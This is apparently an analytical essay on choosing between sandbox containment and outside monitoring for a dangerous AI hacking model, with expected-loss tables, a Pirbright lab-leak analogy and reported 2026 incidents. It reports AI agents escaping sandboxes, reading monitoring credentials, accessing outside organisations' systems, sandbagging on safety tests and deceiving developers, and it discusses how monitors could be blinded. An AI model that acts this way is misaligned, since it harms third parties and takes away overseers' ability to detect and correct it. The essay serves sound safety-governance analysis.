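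The virus escaped through the shared drains that carried Merial's waste to the institute for final treatment. These pipes were part of the containment, even though they lay underground and served two organisations. OpenAI's agents got out in a similar way, through a software package service that many users shared. In both cases, the weak point was a necessary connection between the closed area and something outside it.

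Process Engineering's *Foot & Mouth outbreak linked to process failings* quotes a judgement that the drains did not meet the standard for SAPO Level 4, the strictest licence level under Britain's rules on animal pathogens. The record keeping, maintenance and monitoring of the drains also fell short. Keith Plumb, a biosecurity expert, said the site should have destroyed the virus in the building where people worked with it. According to the article, best practice was to run such pipes above ground, where a leak would presumably be much easier to spot.

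### A regulator with other interests

Pirbright already had outside oversight. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) licensed work with the virus and inspected the laboratories. But Defra also paid the institute for research and relied on it to diagnose animal diseases, so it was both the site's regulator and an important customer. If Defra had stopped work at Pirbright until someone replaced the drains, it would have interrupted services it needed.

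People at the site and at Defra had known about the drains for years. *Independent Review of the safety of UK facilities handling foot-and-mouth disease virus* (Spratt, 2007) found that the pipes were old and needed replacing, but that Merial, the institute and Defra had discussed the matter at length without anyone providing the money. They had time to act, but each organisation had a reason to leave the bill to someone else.

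Iain Anderson, who led a later review of the outbreak, blamed "weaknesses in the total regulatory system" rather than one person. He thought the Defra inspector was doing his best with limited resources, according to the *Sixth Report* of the House of Commons Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills. *UK FMD blamed on 'shabby' facilities* (The Irish Times, 2008) reports that he also found "a creeping degradation of standards" at the site. A second accidental leak occurred in November 2007, after the first investigations had finished. Anderson took this as evidence that communication at Pirbright was still inadequate.

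The government asked Bill Callaghan, a former chair of the Health and Safety Commission, to review the rules. According to The Beef Site's *Confessions at Pirbright*, his task included clarifying the separate roles of funders, regulators and customers. He told the Commons committee that an independent regulator who saw Merial's letters about the drains would have made sure the drains worked. He recommended giving the regulator's role to the Health and Safety Executive, which already oversaw laboratories handling human pathogens.

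Nobody can test Callaghan's claim about what would have happened. The executive might have been short of inspectors too, and its inspectors might have accepted a promise to fix the pipes next year. But his argument is persuasive because Defra already knew about the problem and had the power to withhold a licence. A better monitor would have added little unless it was also more willing to act. A government that licensed an AI developer while depending on its models would have much the same conflict.

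Closing the site would also have had a drawback, because the laboratories that let the virus out were helping the country fight it. A submission in the committee's *Written Evidence* argued that Britain had to keep its capacity for research on dangerous pathogens while reducing the risks.

### How often laboratories fail

Pathogens have also escaped from laboratories other than Pirbright. According to the select committee, smallpox escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham in 1978 and caused the last fatal case in the UK. The best recent worldwide count is probably *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (Blacksell et al., 2024), which found reports of 309 people who had caught infections in laboratories, eight of whom died, and 16 accidental escapes of pathogens. Two of the escapes involved foot-and-mouth virus.

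These numbers are a minimum. Blacksell and colleagues searched published articles and news reports, so they couldn't count accidents that laboratories kept quiet or never noticed, and no worldwide system requires laboratories to report them. Countries with open governments and active journalists probably look worse than they should. About half of the infections came from a single type of salmonella, which is weak evidence about the most secure laboratories. The review also doesn't count how many laboratories worked with each germ, or for how long, so dividing 16 escapes by 22 years gives a rate of reported escapes, not the chance that a particular laboratory will fail. AI developers' incident counts have the same gap.

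Even a complete count would be a poor guide to AI. The foot-and-mouth virus didn't look for the cracked pipe, and it wouldn't have become better at finding cracks by the next inspection. Vets knew its symptoms and which animals it could infect. The strain at Pirbright wasn't circulating in livestock, so investigators could trace it straight to the site once they identified it. OpenAI, by contrast, needed nine days to connect its own agents with the attack on Hugging Face. Officials also had a practised response for when containment failed. They could restrict the movement of animals and cull infected herds, but they still lost thousands of animals.

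## Choosing between the two, and combining them

Before its two months begin, the company with the hacking model has to choose between a sandbox, outside monitoring on its ordinary network, both, or neither. A small calculation can show which facts matter to the choice. It uses seven quantities:

- a is the chance that the AI model attempts something seriously harmful.
- H is the harm the attempt does if nothing stops it.
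- e is the chance that containment fails against the attempt.
- d is the chance that the monitor detects the attempt in time.
- s is the chance that someone then stops it.
- u is the usefulness the company loses by containing the AI model.
- m is the cost of monitoring.

With containment alone, harm requires both an attempt and a failure of containment. The expected harm (the harm multiplied by its probability) is aeH, so the total expected loss is aeH + u. With monitoring alone, the monitor detects and stops an attempt with probability ds, so the total is a(1 − ds)H + m. If the company uses both and they fail independently, the total is ae(1 − ds)H + u + m. If it uses neither, the expected loss is aH.

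The figures in this example are invented, with dollar amounts in millions: a = 0.1, H = 1,000, e = 0.1, d = 0.8, s = 0.5, u = 30 and m = 5. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system.

| Arrangement | Expected harm | Cost of the safeguards | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Monitoring alone | 60 | 5 | 65 |
| Containment alone | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Both | 6 | 35 | 41 |

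Containment alone wins, but only just. Adding the monitor would prevent another 4 million of expected harm at a cost of 5 million.

### Acting on the warning

In this example, the monitor detects four in five attempts, but the company stops only two in five because half the warnings lead to nothing. Perfect detection would reduce the cost of monitoring alone only from 65 to 55. Improving the company's response to warnings, which raises s, would reduce it more. Once s exceeds about 0.81, monitoring alone costs less than containment alone. Using both costs even less until s reaches about 0.83, after which monitoring alone costs the least.

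Before paying for a better monitor, a company that already has a decent one should probably give someone the authority to stop the run. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert on June 27, but the alert did not stop the run.

In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, reports that it can cut off a job's access to model output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If Control Room breaks down, every job loses access. But the 35 seconds start only when a person or monitoring system gives that instruction. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* also notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results, and no figures for how often it has used the system or how many false alarms stopped a job. Control Room makes the response faster, but outsiders can't tell how much it has raised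 s.

### How much harm is at stake

With everything else fixed, the best arrangement depends on aH, the expected harm with no safeguards, so making the harm ten times larger has the same effect as making an attempt ten times more likely.

| Expected harm with no safeguards, in millions | Cheapest arrangement |
|---|---|
| Below 12.5 | Neither |
| 12.5 to 50 | Monitoring alone |
| 50 to 125 | Containment alone |
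| Above 125 | Both |

If H is 10,000 instead of 1,000, the expected harm with no safeguards is 1,000. Containment alone then costs 130, monitoring alone costs 605, and both together cost 95. The monitor still costs 5 million, but a containment failure would now do so much damage that a 40% chance of stopping it is well worth that price.

### When one event defeats both safeguards

The total of 95 holds only if the monitor works just as well after containment fails. Suppose instead that half of all containment failures also stop the monitor from seeing what the AI model does, perhaps because the model gets into the machines that keep the logs. The expected harm then rises from 60 to 80, and the total from 95 to 115.

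At that level of harm, using both safeguards is still better than containment alone, but a common-cause failure can change the answer when the two options are closer in cost. If H is 2,000, containment alone costs 50 and using both costs 47. If half of containment failures also blind the monitor, the cost of using both rises to 51, so the monitor is no longer worth adding.

Two safeguards can fail together if they rely on the same password, contractor or mistaken belief. OpenAI's agents read credentials for the company's security monitoring tool in July. In September, Google joined the list of developers whose tests at Irregular had gone wrong when it confirmed that its Gemini model had accessed three real organisations' systems during tests in May. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* reports that, according to Google, Gemini stopped in all three cases, but only after it had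 gained access.

Using AI models as guards could create another shared weakness, because a guard trained similarly to the model it watches might have the same faults. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI expects models to do most security work soon, including defending against other models.

OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to escape its sandboxes. This is a sensible test, but it could mislead the company if the models deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI wrote in its documentation for Astra that it would "likely be unable to catch" covert sandbagging, according to Transformer, an AI news publication. Researchers warned that misaligned models might also mislead the company about how easy they are to monitor. A model that sandbagged on both kinds of test would make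 e look too low and d look too high, so the company would overestimate both safeguards.

To reduce the overlap, the company could store the monitor's logs where the AI model can't change them, have different staff run the two safeguards, and use a monitor from another supplier. It should also test the safeguards together by letting a test agent out of an inner sandbox into an outer one and checking whether the alert still arrives.

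### When the developer doesn't pay for the harm

The calculation so far counts all the harm, no matter who suffers it. Suppose the developer would bear only a tenth of the original 1,000. For the developer, using neither safeguard then costs 10, monitoring alone costs 11, and containment alone costs 31. It would choose neither, although containment is best for everyone taken together. The developer would prefer monitoring only if it bore more than an eighth of the harm, and containment only if it bore more than half.

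This is the case for outside enforcement even when containment is clearly the right safeguard. The developer, like the company in Shavell's argument, can judge the risk correctly and still choose wrongly. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) argue that AI companies disclose too little about their safety measures and testing for outsiders to verify their claims or assign liability properly.

To make containment the developer's cheapest option, a regulator would have to set the expected penalty for running the AI model without it above 21 million. If the regulator had a 50% chance of finding out, the fine would have to exceed 42 million. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million for each violation of a developer's own safety framework, and that it isn't clear what counts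 as a violation.

*Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), the Institute for Security and Technology's review of one developer's policy proposals, observes that liability for severe harm is what would give the other proposed duties consequences. But the proposals state liability as a single principle, so policymakers would still have to write a workable standard. Insurance could help if the developer can't pay. Brundage and colleagues suggest that governments require AI companies bidding for public contracts to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks.

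Outsiders may also doubt that the company will keep its sandbox shut. If they think there is a 20% chance that managers will leave it open to meet a deadline, the chance that containment fails rises from 10% to 28%. With the original harm of 1,000, containment alone then costs 58 and both together cost about 52, so the monitor is now worth adding, although it wasn't when the company was trustworthy.

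### What the calculation leaves out

Nobody knows a, the chance of an attempt, for a new hacking model, but the company can still work out how wrong its guesses would have to be to change the decision. With the original figures, containment beats monitoring unless containment fails against more than 35% of attempts, which is more useful to know than the exact total of 40.

The calculation assumes only one attempt. If an AI model made ten attempts, each with an independent 10% chance of success, it would have a 65% chance of getting out at least once. If it learned from its failures, the chance would be higher.

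The choice of safeguard can also change *a*, since a blocked agent may look for a way out. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* recommends giving agents a permitted way to give up, such as reporting that they are blocked or asking for help. This might reduce the risk more cheaply than a stronger sandbox.

Some benefits of letting a system act are hard to measure. OpenAI found that limited internal use of its model for long tasks revealed kinds of failure that its earlier tests had missed, and it then built new tests based on them. A company that keeps its model in a very restrictive sandbox might not discover such failures until later, so an estimate of what containment gives up should include this lost knowledge as well as the lost work.

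The calculation's main limitation is that it uses averages, so a certain loss of $10 million counts the same as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10 billion. That may be acceptable for property damage that the developer can pay for, but not for mass deaths or irreversible harm. In those cases, the company should insist on a very low chance of failure, whatever the average cost.

### Conditions for each choice

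The same comparison can guide the choice when there are no reliable figures.

- Containment is the better single safeguard if the harm could happen before anyone can respond, or if nobody can undo it. It also needs to leave the system useful. Quarantine had the same advantage over symptom checks when people could infect others before they felt ill.
- Monitoring alone makes sense if the work requires real access, the possible harm is modest and reversible, and warning signs appear early. Someone with the authority to stop the system must be on duty whenever it runs.
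- Both are worthwhile if a single failure would be very costly, or if outsiders have reason to distrust the developer. The second safeguard has to keep working when the first one fails.
- Neither is reasonable only if the system could do little harm even when it behaves badly, so the hacking model doesn't qualify.

The right choice between containment and monitoring can change over the life of one system. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company relies heavily on sandboxing and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment. Once employees use the model for practical work, they can give it access to the internet, Slack and the company's code. OpenAI then relies more on alignment, controls on the wider system, and live monitoring.

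This order fits the calculation if *a* has fallen by the time *u* rises. But the company needs evidence that *a* has fallen, because its staff will want to use the model whether or not it has become safer.

The company in the two-month case could also divide the work between two models. The current model can look for weaknesses in copies of the company's software without leaving a sandbox. Helping engineers with research is harder to confine, so the company could give that job to a model with weaker hacking skills.

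### Containment first

A developer can cut off a model's internet access today without waiting for an auditor, a law or an understanding of the model's goals. A barrier can also block actions as the model attempts them. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train its frontier models with no live internet access, given the current state of alignment research, monitoring and internet security.

But the people who rely on a barrier may be wrong about how well it works. Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI thought it had controlled its agents' internet access. It now says the incident showed why it shouldn't rely on sandboxing alone. On September 20, after OpenAI had spent two months tightening its controls, a model in training used a configuration fault to get limited internet access.

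That objection is a strong reason not to rely on containment alone, but a weak reason not to start with it. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the September escape within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The developer should build the containment before running a dangerous system, and assume that it has a flaw.

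### Outside scrutiny first

The argument for starting with third-party monitoring is that the developer chooses the sandbox, estimates how well it works, and saves money if the estimate is favourable, so outsiders have little reason to accept its figures. An assessor with a broad enough remit can also find systems that the developer never thought to confine, or incidents that it decided not to publicise. Google, for example, reportedly didn't disclose Gemini's intrusions at first because it judged that the three organisations had suffered no damage.

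But scrutiny takes time to arrange, its findings often arrive late, and it doesn't stop anything by itself. Starting with scrutiny makes sense for a government deciding how to regulate the industry over the next five years, but much less sense for a company about to switch on a dangerous model within days.

### Not running the system

If every arrangement costs more than the system is worth, nobody should run it. With the original figures, the cheapest arrangement costs 40 million, so the hacking model should stay off if two months of its unrestricted work would be worth less than that. But a developer that bears a tenth of the harm would run it if the work were worth more than 10 million. If the work is worth 25 million, the developer gains by running the model, but everyone else loses more than the developer gains.

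Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, would accept some expected damage from AI training if OpenAI could easily pay for it and did. He thinks damage with no limit is a very different matter. He also quotes Sean Heelan, who argues that a developer should train a model only if it can guarantee that the model won't interfere with other people's systems, and that any difficulty in giving that guarantee is the developer's problem.

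Developers stopped some work in 2026, but not for long. After the September escape, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on October 1, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments*. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and went beyond what users had authorised, but it still hoped to train new models from the same base. In August, Axios had written of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither is stopping" (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026).

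The best objection to stopping is that rivals may carry on, and a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to them. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary, describes a proposal in which OpenAI makes this argument. OpenAI therefore wants all developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before they pass each of a set of common safety thresholds. It hasn't settled where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass it.

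The objection is a good reason to seek rules that bind everyone, but it doesn't justify running a system with inadequate safeguards, because a sandbox is no more secure when competitors are reckless. OpenAI also clearly stands to benefit from the argument, although its pauses suggest that it will accept some competitive disadvantage.

A developer can also keep its largest training run on hold while using smaller runs to study how models behave and whether its safeguards work, as OpenAI did in August. The smaller runs gave OpenAI some of the knowledge it would have lost by stopping completely, at less risk than continuing the largest run.

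### How the two safeguards help each other

A barrier gives the monitor time. When OpenAI replayed its records of the Hugging Face incident through its expanded monitoring system, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, which would have left more than 30 hours to stop them.

OpenAI ran this test itself, on an incident it already understood, with a system it had improved since then. The September escape is better evidence because the monitors had to catch it as it happened.

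In the original example, suppose the extra time raises s from 0.5 to 0.9 when the company uses both safeguards. The cost of using both then falls from 41 to about 38, and the monitor becomes worth having. A sandbox should also make the monitor's job easier. A connection to an outside server is one of thousands on the company's ordinary network, but in a sandbox that is supposed to have no outside connections, a single one is reason enough to stop the run.

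The outside monitor can in turn help with containment by testing the barrier. If its tests helped the company reduce e from 0.1 to 0.05, expected harm under containment alone would fall by 5 million, or by 50 million if H were 10,000.

### How they get in each other's way

Developers protect a dangerous model by limiting who can see its weights, its code and the details of its safeguards, but each of these limits can also shut out an assessor.

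Giving assessors access also gives attackers another way in. Suppose H is 10,000 and the company uses both safeguards. If the extra access raises e from 0.1 to 0.15, the total cost rises from 95 to 125, still slightly below the 130 for containment without an assessor. If e rises above about 0.16, the company would be safer without the assessor.

These figures don't justify much of the secrecy, because companies already manage similar risks. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies routinely show sensitive information to financial auditors, potential buyers and penetration testers (who try to break into systems to find weaknesses). An outsider can also learn a lot about a sandbox without seeing the model's weights. For example, a tester can check whether the sandbox can reach the internet by putting a harmless program inside it and seeing whether any message gets out.

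### Safety cases

A developer should be able to explain why its chosen safeguard is good enough. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety-critical industries do this with a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that AI developers use them too.

Stelling and colleagues describe the three usual arguments in an AI safety case: the model is unable to do serious harm, safeguards would prevent the harm, or the model is unlikely to attempt it. The company in the two-month case can't use the first argument, because it wants the model for its hacking skills. Unless it can show that the model is very unlikely to misbehave, it has to argue that its safeguards will work. It would then need evidence for e, d and s, and for its assumption that the sandbox and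 the monitor won't fail together.

On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

Much of the proposal concerns containment and monitoring. Developers would use versions of the model saved during training to attack the sandbox and would test every service the model could touch. They would also keep tamper-proof records of what agents did, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Testing every service would include the package service through which OpenAI's agents got out in May.

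According to ITHome's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, several senior managers would each have a veto over a run, and the managers responsible for the run would answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. A run would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert in time. That rule wouldn't have stopped the June run, because the on-call staff did respond to the alert. OpenAI's separate August rule, which makes pausing the default, would have been more useful in that case.

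By November OpenAI required an approved safety case for every research job in which a model acts as an agent. The September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company. The two-month project could fall outside these rules unless the company counted it as research.

Mowshowitz welcomes the proposal but would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that no single level of management holds all the power. He also worries about safety cases that work through a list of known risks, since the dangerous one may not be on the list. His most useful suggestion is to count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard blocks it. A company that records only successful escapes will learn about e but very little about a, and it could conclude that the model is well behaved when the sandbox is actually blocking its attempts.

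### Who checks the boundary

All the approvals in OpenAI's proposal come from inside the company. An outside check would make its safety cases much more convincing, but developers had promised very little outside checking before the 2026 incidents.

Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies against 65 criteria drawn from aviation, nuclear power and other high-risk industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The median for risk treatment, which includes containment and checking that safeguards keep working, was 21%. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit, and independent oversight was largely absent. Stelling and colleagues conclude that without more specific, binding commitments or independent oversight, outsiders have little basis for judging whether the companies' practices are adequate.

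The study scored written promises, so a company could have done more or less than its framework said. It also used "containment" mainly to mean information security that stops people from stealing a model and stops the model from copying itself out. A company could score well on containment in that sense and still have a test sandbox with an open internet connection.

An outside check should include verifying the boundary while the agent is running. *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* argues that this is necessary because a check made beforehand can miss a later change. The assessor would also need to confirm that the logs are complete, which they weren't in Anthropic's first review, and should watch the actual model try to get out.

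People hired to test a sandbox by attacking it might reasonably worry about being sued. Brundage and colleagues recommend legal protection for good-faith auditors who follow established practices, as long as victims still have someone to hold liable.

Governments could do the checking themselves. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, because there are only about five leading developers, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. But independent assessors might still not be competent at containment, as AISI's own tests in July showed.

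None of the four assessments OpenAI announced in November has the sandbox as its stated subject. METR and Redwood's earlier work on OpenAI's monitors gives outsiders some evidence about d, but outsiders still depend mostly on OpenAI's own account for e and s. Testing the sandbox could be quicker than most of the work now under way, and it wouldn't require assessors to read anyone's Slack messages.
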